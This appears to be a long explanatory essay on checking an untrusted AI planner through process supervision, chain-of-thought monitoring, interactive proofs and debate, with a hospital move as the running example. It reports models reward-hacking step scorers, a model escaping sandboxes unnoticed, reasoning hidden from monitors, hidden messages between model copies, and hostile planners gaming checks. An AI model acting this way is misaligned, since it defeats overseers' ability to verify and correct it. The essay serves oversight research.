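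The hospital is in a better position than a journal. Its software can compare every step with the record, and the hospital can demand a reason for each departure, since some will be sensible. A dishonest scientist can run a study before registering it, but the hospital can prevent the equivalent by withholding the patient records until the planner has committed to its formula.

### Supervising an AI system's reasoning

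*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by the nonprofit research organization Ought, applies a similar idea to AI. It contrasts systems trained on final results with systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly. Supervising steps lets people use AI where results come too late or never, as in long-range forecasts and policy decisions, and leaves no measure of results for the system to game. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), the purest version is a system that imitates actions a human supervisor would approve in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools.

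The hospital's reviewers are in that position because they have to decide on Friday. But the argument about gaming mostly concerns training. A system that nobody rewards for results has less incentive to learn to fake them. This may make a hostile planner less likely, but it doesn't help reviewers who already have one.

The early experiments were in mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that models trained on judgments of each step did better than models trained on judgments of the whole solution, at every amount of data tested. Models trained by checking only the final answer did worst, apparently because this method also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), the model trained on steps solved 78% of a set of competition problems, and its developers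 released 800,000 human judgments of individual steps.

*FindTheFlaws* leaves open whether this success carries over to medicine or law, where steps are less orderly and mistakes less clear. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) predicted that judgments of steps and judgments of results would agree more closely in mathematics than in other fields. It also warns that a system doesn't become process-based just by writing out its reasoning, since its trainers may still reward only the answer.

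*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the final answer teaches guessing, because guessing an answer and then verifying it always beats giving up, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a real derivation. Guessing does no harm if the final check is complete, as it is for a formal proof. No complete check exists for a hospital plan, so reviewers would want to know if an answer was guessed.

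### Models that learn to please the checker

People can't read every step, so developers train a second model to score them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reward for step *z*ₜ in answering question *x* as

*r*ₜ = log *q*(*z*ₜ is correct | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ),

where *q* is the scoring model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, given the question and everything written so far. The reward therefore depends on whether a step looks correct to the scoring model, and the textbook warns that a system may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

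*VeriGate* (2026) reports a case of this. A model trained on step scores alone quickly earned higher scores, but its share of correct final answers barely changed. One tidy, step-by-step solution scored highly despite a fundamental error. The paper's remedy is to use step scores only when checking the final answer gives the model nothing to learn from, but that still requires a final answer to check.

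Models can also exploit the way a checker counts. If a solution is scored by its share of correct steps, one with four steps and one mistake scores 3/4 (75%). Splitting the three correct steps into twelve trivial ones raises the score to 12/13 (92%), with the same mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) observed models inflating their step counts in this way. Under another scoring rule, models put the whole solution into a single step to score 1/1. A hospital that graded its planner on the share of decisions with a good justification could expect the planner to add hundreds of trivial decisions that are easy to justify.

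*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the hospital's procedure. The researchers turned a written policy into a program that checks both whether a decision is right and why the model reached it. They then trained a small model against weakened versions of this program, while the exact version scored every answer. Training on one lenient checker lowered the exact version's score in every repetition, significantly in most, and the model exploited another lenient checker even more. Exact checks were possible because the policy was already executable. Most of a hospital procedure isn't executable, so its checkers would have to be lenient somewhere.

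All these models adapted to their checkers over many rounds of training. A planner that is allowed to resubmit after each rejection has a similar opportunity to adapt, which is a reason to limit resubmissions.

### Is the written reasoning a true record?

Today's models usually work through hard problems in text, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text looks like the ideal log for a procedure check. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions. After a hacking incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents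 if it had been running.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), which reports that statement, sets out what the method requires. The model must be unable to solve hard problems without written reasoning, and the text must be readable and match the computation. A monitor must also catch harmful behavior from the text, and catch more of it than it would from the actions alone.

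The evidence that monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning weakened during 2026. Early that year, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning on request, which suggested that they couldn't easily hide things from a monitor. In September it reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind also called its newest model harder to monitor, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative.

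UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the figures:

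- Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved contest problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only its actions.

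The escape figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The monitor also had to recognize misbehavior, which is harder than confirming that a planner opened a required file.

An independent estimate supports the figure for unwritten reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had earlier forecast that models could pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028.

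This trend is hard to separate from progress in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training tended to be better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to model architecture also improved it. Later training could make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence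 of the link and urges all leading developers to publish their figures.

Developers can partly counteract the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful to monitors. However, a monitor can predict a plan perfectly from reasoning that omits the motive for it. Training against suspicious content is riskier because, as Davies and Bearman note, it pressures models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behavior.

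Another approach is to make the answer depend on the written record. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that nobody can verify that a chain of thought led to the answer. But if one call to a model writes the reasoning, and a separate call has to solve the task from that text alone, the reasoning must have played a part. In the hospital, one copy of the planner could write an assessment of each ward, and a fresh copy that sees only the assessments could draw up the schedule. The first copy might still pass a hidden message to the second through its choice of words, the same kind of channel as the order of the patients.

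The hospital should therefore treat the planner's written reasons as claims to check, not as a record of its thinking. File requests, signed measurements and recomputed scores don't depend on the chain of thought, so they remain useful even if none of the planner's scheming appears there.

### Following every step in bad faith

A malicious planner can carry out the whole procedure and supply a bad judgment at each step:

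| Step | Departure that reviewers can prove | Bad judgment that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula | Changing it after seeing the patients | A formula that ignores the time of night |
| Signed files | Entering six minutes for a lift that takes ten | A distorted estimate of something nobody has measured |
| Nurses' objections | Leaving one unanswered | A persuasive but wrong answer |
| Three schedules | Scoring only one | Two feeble alternatives |
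| Final choice | Submitting a schedule that nobody scored | A plausible excuse for preferring a worse one |

Each bad judgment can be small. Suppose the planner calculates a patient's risk by multiplying ten estimates and sets each one 5% too low. The calculated risk is then about 40% too low (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), yet experts could honestly differ by 5% on any of the ten estimates. More steps would give the planner more places to introduce small errors.

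Still, the procedure protects against some serious harms. If the engineers' signed file shows that a ventilated patient's new room lacks a second oxygen outlet, the planner can't omit or alter that file without the reviewers noticing. It also can't quietly collect medical records that the procedure doesn't call for, because the hospital's computers log each request and can refuse it. In general, the procedure protects against harms that require the planner to ignore available evidence, use information it has no reason to see, or change the criteria late, but not against harms that depend only on how the planner weighs evidence everyone can see.

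The procedure also requires the planner to make specific predictions that people can check against outcomes. Suppose it gave each of 100 patients a 2% risk of getting worse on the way, and 12 of them did. If the estimates were accurate and the cases independent, the chance of 12 or more getting worse would be less than one in a million. The hospital would then have strong evidence against the planner, but too late to help those patients. A planner that lied about a single patient would pass this test, because about two of the 100 should get worse even if every estimate is honest.

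## What can be proved when human judgment is part of the specification?

A check on procedure often ends with a person's judgment, such as the nurse's decision about whether the planner has really answered an objection. A program can't make that decision, but it can determine when to ask for it and what to do with the reply. Theorists have recently studied what an untrusted AI system can prove about programs that include human judgments as steps in the computation.

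### Judgment as an oracle

Suppose the hospital lists 2,500 possible mishaps, from a stuck lift to a lost drug chart, and wants to know whether the plan would work well in each case for each of the hospital's 400 patients. A doctor can answer each of these million questions yes or no. A short program could go through them all and accept the plan if at least 90% of the answers are yes. At a minute per question, the doctor would need almost two years without a break to answer them all.

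Theorists treat the doctor as an *oracle*, a function that a program can query but not inspect. If *C* is the program, *x* the plan and *O* the oracle, then *C*ᴼ(*x*) = 1 means that the program accepts the plan based on the doctor's answers. The planner is the prover and has to convince the reviewers that *C*ᴼ(*x*) = 1. The reviewers want to be sure after asking the doctor only a few of the million questions.

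The hospital has to write the program exactly, but it doesn't have to define "copes well", because the doctor decides that. Villa and colleagues had to assume a test φ for acceptable results. The hospital has such a test, which combines a written program with human judgment.

### Why the classical proofs fail

IP = PSPACE, one of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a much weaker verifier of the result of any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory. The verifier turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1 but can also be evaluated at other numbers, so the verifier can test the prover's claims at random numbers from a large range. A false claim almost always gives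 a wrong value there, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points.

A doctor can't take part in such a test. Suppose one digit of a question is 0 for a morning transfer and 1 for an afternoon transfer. The verifier may need the doctor's answer when that digit is 17, which doesn't correspond to any transfer. The theorem therefore does not *relativize*, meaning that the proof system can fail when the computation being checked can question an arbitrary oracle.

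*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that UK AISI's alignment team holds that "an interactive proof result must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team means this as a rule of thumb for tasks that people have to judge. It doesn't apply where an ordinary program can do all the checking, as with a formal proof. Debate, in which a second AI argues against the first, does relativize, but Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming that one of the two AIs is truthful.

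### When every judgment counts

With a single prover, no method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves this for the random oracle model, or ROM, in which the oracle's answer to each question is random but never changes. Roughly, for any number of steps *t*, some computation of that length cannot be checked with far fewer than *t* questions to the oracle, so the verifier gains little over running the computation itself. The theorem covers proofs with many rounds of interaction, and even proofs that only have to withstand cheaters with limited computing power.

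To see why, suppose the hospital accepts a plan only if the doctor answers yes to all million questions. One doctor answers yes to every question, and a second answers yes to all but one. An honest planner must be able to convince the reviewers when the first doctor is the judge. When the second doctor is the judge, a dishonest planner can send the reviewers the same messages by pretending that the remaining answer was also yes. The reviewers can detect the lie only by asking that one question. If they ask 1,000 questions at random, their chance of finding it is 0.1%.

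Barbara and colleagues also proved that, for some claims that only assert that an acceptable plan exists, what the prover sends must be roughly as long as the plan itself. This holds even if the verifier may ask the oracle many more questions than the computation has steps.

A doctor's judgments follow patterns, unlike a random oracle's answers. For example, a doctor who approves a transfer at 10:00 will probably approve it at 10:05. Reviewers could use such patterns to ask fewer questions. But a hostile planner would put the flaw where a pattern breaks down, so reviewers could rely on the pattern only if the hospital also specified exactly where it holds.

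### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues escape the impossibility result by restricting the program. They call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give a compact definition. Let ℓ be the number of questions, *w* a list of claimed answers, and *q*ⱼ(*w*) the *j*th question that the program asks if it receives the answers in *w*. The program is ε-robust on the plan *x* if

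*C*(*x*, *w*) = *C*ᴼ(*x*)

for every list *w* in which at most εℓ of the answers *w*ⱼ differ from *O*(*q*ⱼ(*w*)). The questions depend on *w* because one answer can determine what the program asks next.

If a program is 5% robust, a wrong output requires more than 5% of the answers to be wrong. Reviewers who check 90 answers at random then miss all the wrong ones with probability at most

0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099,

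or just under 1%. This number doesn't depend on how many questions there are, so the doctor needs an hour and a half instead of two years. By contrast, if a single wrong answer among a million decides the result, 90 checks find it with a probability of 0.009%, and the reviewers would need 990,000 checks to find it 99% of the time.

The hospital's 90% rule isn't always robust. If the doctor would say yes to 89.9% of the questions, the planner can reach 90% by falsifying one answer in a thousand. The hospital can solve this by leaving a margin. Suppose the managers would be content with a score of 85%, but the planner has to prove 90%. The planner must then falsify more than 5% of the answers to get a plan below 85% accepted. A plan that scores between 85% and 90% may still be accepted if the planner falsifies fewer answers, but the managers would be content with that plan.

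### How the proof works

Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol for robust computations has four steps:

1. The planner runs the hospital's program from beginning to end and records every question with the doctor's answer.
2. It commits to the record with a *hash tree*. It computes a short fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one is left, called the root. It sends the root to the reviewers.
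3. It proves that it has a record that matches the root, and that the program asks exactly the recorded questions and accepts the plan when it receives the recorded answers.
4. The reviewers choose entries at random. The planner reveals them, and the reviewers put the same questions to the doctor and compare the answers.

In the fourth step, the planner can't replace an entry without changing the root. To show that an entry belongs to a tree of a million entries, the planner only has to send about 20 other fingerprints.

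The third step no longer involves the doctor, because the recorded answers replace the oracle. The statement to be proved is now only about a program and a list of answers, and a 1992 protocol by Joe Kilian provides short proofs of such statements. If the plan is bad and the program still accepts it with the recorded answers, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be wrong. The planner fixed these answers before it knew which ones the reviewers would check.

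The GMW compiler makes each party prove that it followed its own program. Here the proof refers only to the reviewers' program, so nobody needs to specify how an honest planner finds a plan.

In the theory, an honest planner can ask the oracle all million questions. A real planner would have to predict most of the doctor's answers. If an honest planner's predictions were 99% accurate, it would match the doctor on all 90 checks only about 40% of the time. The reviewers could tolerate a few mismatches if they made more checks. With 400 checks and up to ten mismatches allowed, this honest planner would fail less than 0.3% of the time, and a planner with more than 5% false answers would pass less than 1% of the time. Allowing mismatches would also help if the doctor answered differently on Friday than on Monday, though the theory assumes that the oracle's answers never change.

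The hash tree is secure only against cheaters who can't find two records with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that works against cheaters with unlimited computing power. The main obstacle is that some questions depend on earlier answers. For example, if the doctor says that a patient can't travel at noon, the program may ask about three o'clock. Without a commitment, the planner could use one set of noon answers to justify the questions about three o'clock and another set to justify the final result. The planner therefore first sends a checksum of each level of questions and answers. Many records share a checksum, but no two records close to the right one do, which is enough to hold the planner to a single record. The number of questions for the doctor grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

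### Oracles that are polynomials

Another protocol by Chen and colleagues needs only one question to the oracle and doesn't require robustness, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial.

For example, suppose the oracle squares a number and returns the remainder after division by 101. The program asks for the squares of 2, 3 and 4, and the answers are 4, 9 and 16. The prover writes the questions as a polynomial *G*(*z*) = *z* + 1, whose values at 1, 2 and 3 are the three questions. The answers are the values of *F*(*z*) = (*z* + 1)² at the same points. The prover commits to both polynomials, and the rules limit *F* to degree 2.

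A cheater who wants the last answer to be 17 has to commit to a different polynomial. The only one of degree 2 that gives 4, 9 and 17 is

(*z* + 1)² + 51(*z* − 1)(*z* − 2).

The cheater's polynomial differs from the honest one at 99 of the 101 possible values of *z*. If the verifier picks *z* = 10, for example, the oracle returns 20 as the square of 11, but the cheater's polynomial gives 56. So one random question exposes the lie 98% of the time, and in practice the range of numbers is so large that the cheater has almost no chance of escaping detection. The argument with the two doctors fails here because two different polynomials of low degree can't differ at just one point.

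Any table of data can be extended to a polynomial of this kind, so the protocol could help the hospital check computations on its medical records if someone the hospital trusts can evaluate the extended table. The protocol doesn't work for the doctor, who would again have to answer questions about transfers that don't exist. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn to imitate.

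### Rewinding the planner

People often control the computer on which an AI system runs, so they can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, just as users of a self-correcting program can reset it. Guan and colleagues call a proof that relies on this ability a *rewindable interactive proof*.

Rewinding serves the same purpose as a commitment. Suppose the planner has computed its record but hasn't sent it. If the reviewers ask for entry 17 and then entry 4,052, the planner could adjust the second answer to fit the first. If they restore the planner's saved state between the questions, it has no trace of the first when it receives the second. Each answer then depends only on the saved state and the question, which binds the planner to one complete record. The planner also stores the record and every step of the program in an error-correcting code, so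 the reviewers can check the whole computation by reading only a few positions.

Because the planner is bound to its record without cryptography, the proof holds even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. This protection may matter more if AI systems undermine cryptographic assumptions. As a reason for caution, Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that, if correct, would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some problems take to solve. A follow-up paper assumes these results are correct and gives a faster way to solve the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends.

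The table compares the protocols, where *d* is the number of levels of questions:

| Protocol | Requirement | Questions to the oracle | Cheaters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, checksums | Robust computation | About *d*/ε | All |
| Chen and colleagues, hash tree | Robust computation | About 1/ε | Those with limited computing power |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomials | Low-degree oracle | 1 | Those with limited computing power |
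| Guan and colleagues, rewinding | Robust computation | About 1/ε | All that the verifier can fully rewind |

Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee in the table's last entry fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A planner that can write to a shared file, send an email or leave a note for another copy of itself could record the first question and read it before answering the second. A clock could also help, since the planner could answer from one record before noon and from another afterwards. The hospital would have to seal the planner off during the questioning, which is hard if the planner uses tools.

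### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six nonzero pixels of an image, with 59.4% accuracy. For each image, a program ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the predictions matched it. The number of sets ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

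The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle questions at every size. The typical program was about 31% robust, so the chance that 77 checks miss every wrong answer is 0.69⁷⁷, or less than one in two trillion. At the largest size, the verifier asked 840,000 times fewer questions than the program and took about an eighth of the time needed to run it directly. Below about seven million sets, running the program directly was faster. The timing comparison is unfavorable to the protocol because looking up the classifier's stored answers took almost no time. With a doctor as the oracle, the number of questions would matter much more than computing time. For the largest programs, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

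The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes, and the protocol's security rests on the mathematical proof. The experiment is weak evidence that real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the smallest program was at least 12.5% robust. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover, by sampling about as many sets of pixels as it checked.

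The hospital could also estimate its percentage by sampling, but the planner's record is more useful here because the margin is narrower. To tell a score of 85% from one of 90% with a 1% risk of error either way, the reviewers would need about 930 random questions without the record, or 90 checks with it if an honest planner's record is exact. The planner's help is essential when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the reviewers can't pick a question from the middle without running everything before it.

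### Who writes the questions?

All these protocols require the verifier to have the program. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation because people don't know how to do the task.

The hospital only needs a program that reviews a plan for the move, not one that produces the plan, and the program's questions can be much vaguer than a formal rule. It could show a doctor one page of the plan and ask whether anything on it is worrying. The doctor might then object to a dying patient's long wait in a corridor, even if nobody had written a rule about it. The specification can therefore include some of the intended semantics that people recognize but can't list.

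But the doctor judges only what the program shows. If the planner sends the senior nurses to the new building a few at a time, each page may look harmless. The hospital would then be protected only if the program also showed the doctor the staffing as a whole. Someone has to decide in advance which parts of the plan people should see together.

The program could leave that decision to the doctor by asking, after each answer, what to look at next. The written part would be very short, but the computation would be much less robust. If the doctor would have asked to see the oxygen supply but the planner records a request to see the laundry, every later question follows from that one false answer, even if the planner answers all the others truthfully.

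### Does a plan's value tolerate a few errors?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption where people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they leave open how to turn this into a theory.

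Asking more people protects against accidental mistakes but does little against a planner that chooses where to lie. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if *N* judgments are all yes, and the hospital asks *k* doctors for each one. To reverse one judgment, the planner has to falsify just over half of the *k* answers to that question. That is about 1/(2*N*) of all *Nk* answers, regardless of *k*. With ten judgments, the fraction is about 5%, which random checks can catch, but with a million it is one in two million, which they would probably miss.

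Whether the hospital's task is robust therefore depends on what its managers want to know. Judging the plan's general quality is a robust task, because a few wrong answers hardly change an average, but judging its safety often isn't. A plan that copes well with 999,999 combinations of patient and mishap could still cut off a ward's oxygen in the millionth, and it would pass the 90% rule even if every answer were honest. If the hospital instead makes that one answer decisive, the program is no longer robust and random checks can't protect it.

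The hospital can partly avoid this by putting every question about oxygen directly to the doctor and using random checks where a few errors are tolerable. This works if there are few dangerous questions and the hospital knows which they are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats the same issue as a separate part of the argument that an AI system is safe. Developers must first show that the system errs in at most a fraction ε of cases, and then that this error rate cannot lead to unacceptable outcomes.

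### Is the judge right?

The theorems define a correct result by the oracle's answers, so if the doctor approves something dangerous, the protocol proves only that the doctor approves it.

Robustness allows for some errors by the doctor, but they count toward the same limit as the planner's lies. Suppose a fixed list of questions gives the right verdict as long as at most 5% of the answers are wrong, and the doctor is wrong on 3%. Lies in another 2% could then reverse the verdict, so the reviewers need 228 checks instead of 90 to keep the risk below 1%. The doctor's error rate also has to stay within 3% on the submitted plan, which a hostile planner would design to look safe. The hospital's program should at least word the questions, so that the planner can't also choose persuasive phrasing.

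*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses only the 92 pairs for which they reported strong confidence in their judgments. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgments only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

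With only 92 pairs, the scores are imprecise. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would match Fable 5's result about 4% of the time. A reader of the online version of *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked best. Baig and colleagues built it because automating safety research requires models that do well at tasks whose results are hard to verify, and planning for a hospital is also such a task. Suppose the hospital's doctors agreed with each other no more often than these researchers did. An honest planner would then fail about 21 of the 90 checks if it predicted the doctors' answers as well as a colleague could. The reviewers could recognize a dishonest planner only if it had to give far more than 23% false answers to produce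 a wrong result. AI judges could answer all million questions cheaply, but at 60% agreement the hospital would learn little from their answers about what its doctors think.

Doctors may agree on whether a ventilated patient can safely spend ten minutes in a lift much more often than researchers agree on which project is better. Before the move, the hospital could measure how often doctors agree by asking several of them the same questions separately. This would not reveal a mistake that they all make, and a planner with more knowledge than the doctors could produce a plan that relies on such a mistake.

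## Does a second AI arguing against the plan remove the need for a specification?

A second AI system that knows as much as the planner might spot a mistake that all the hospital's doctors make, and warn them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The judge only needs to understand the small claim still in dispute at the end, not the whole question.

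### How a debate narrows a dispute

Both AI systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge only has to assess the claim about passports, whereas a full comparison would cover every possible destination.

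The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues consider this an empirical question, but they show how it can work in mathematics, using a method for counting prime numbers. The same method suits the hospital's program that asks a doctor a million questions about the plan. Suppose the planner says that the doctor would answer yes 930,000 times, but the true figure is 880,000. The planner must divide its figure between the first 500,000 questions and the rest. Because the two parts add up to 930,000, at least one is false. The critic, the AI that argues against the plan, points to a false part, and the planner must divide that part again. After 20 rounds only one question is left, and the doctor answers it.

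Debate works even if the hospital accepts a plan only when all million answers are yes, and the correct answer to just one of them is no. A single prover can't efficiently prove such a claim, because the computation isn't robust. In a debate, the critic points the doctor to the false answer. Debate also relativizes, since the doctor only has to answer a question about a real transfer.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits of the transcript the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

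These results assume that one side is truthful and that both have unlimited computing power. In the counting example, the critic must know which part is false. If the planner and the critic are copies of one hostile model, the critic might concede, and the doctor would never see the disputed question. The critic might also make the same mistake as the planner. Training each side to beat the other is meant to give the critic a reason to object, but the hospital would have to trust that the training worked.

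### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Factoring gives an example. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose an honest debater has run such a test on a number with 617 digits. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. For 8,633, it could point to the range that contains 89. For a number with 617 digits, always choosing the right range would mean factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do. The honest debater therefore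 has to guess, and the dishonest debater wins because the dispute almost always ends at a small range that contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since anyone can see that finding a factor is much harder than running the test. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. To construct one, the debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues from this sub-claim, then repeats the procedure. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

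A dishonest critic can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that a long, correct argument probably contains an error somewhere. The judge learns little from checking one step and finding it correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. The argument must then be short, or remain correct unless it contains many flaws. When the critic can't find the flaw, debate therefore needs much the same robustness as a proof by a single prover.

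Sabotage could be worse than honest disagreement, because two equally capable AIs don't necessarily know the same things. Someone who multiplies two huge primes knows the factors of the result, while an equally capable opponent doesn't. A planner that deliberately hid a flaw in the hospital's plan could have the same advantage over the AI arguing against it.

### Writing everything down, or estimating the risk

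One remedy is to make the planner write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the critic repeats the computation, finds a step the planner got wrong, and asks the judge about it. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. The paper also proves a version for judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question.

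The drawback is that an AI's reasoning may be short in its own terms but infeasibly long in a form that people can judge, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out. The planner could write out a million predictions of a doctor's answers, but its estimate of one patient's risk might draw on patterns in thousands of earlier cases. Justifying those patterns to a doctor could take far more steps than using them.

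Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the parts under dispute. *Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, keeps this advantage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the original theorem. The critic's job is different here. The planner splits its claim into sub-claims, and the critic estimates the probability that each is true. The planner then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The planner earns points if the next round, or finally the judge, shows that it was right.

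Suppose exactly one of 100 sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The critic can give each a 99% chance of being true and still maintain that the conclusion is false. The planner has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but it will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which the estimate is off by only one percentage point. If it splits that sub-claim into another 100 in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01 points, so the planner gets almost no reward. The planner therefore can't win by hiding the flaw from both sides, because the critic no longer has to find it.

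However, a dishonest critic could use the same estimates against a true argument that depends on every sub-claim. The theorem therefore guarantees success only for an honest planner whose argument is stable, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, including true ones. It also limits dishonesty only on average over many questions, and the critic's winning strategy may depend on the planner's. The bound on the critic's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. For ten sub-claims, this factor is more than a billion.

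### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol in October 2026 that works on each question separately. In their example, people will accept a statistical assumption if a majority of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice, who wants the assumption accepted, says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the majority claim is false, at least one-sixth of all the papers must be among those she misreported. Bob, the critic, picks a random paper from the two-thirds, so he finds a lie with probability at least

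(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice misreported. But if Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false report could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to such errors.

*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, measures this for any rule that combines sub-claims. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, Alice's lies have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

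| Claim about 99 papers | False reports needed to reverse it | ρ | Chance that one check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support it, and 50 are enough | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 support it, and 50 are enough | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 support it, and all are needed | 1 | 99 | 1% |

A sub-claim about a paper may itself be hard to judge, so the full protocol repeats the procedure:

1. Alice answers the main question.
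2. She splits it into sub-claims and answers each one. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to her main answer, or she loses.
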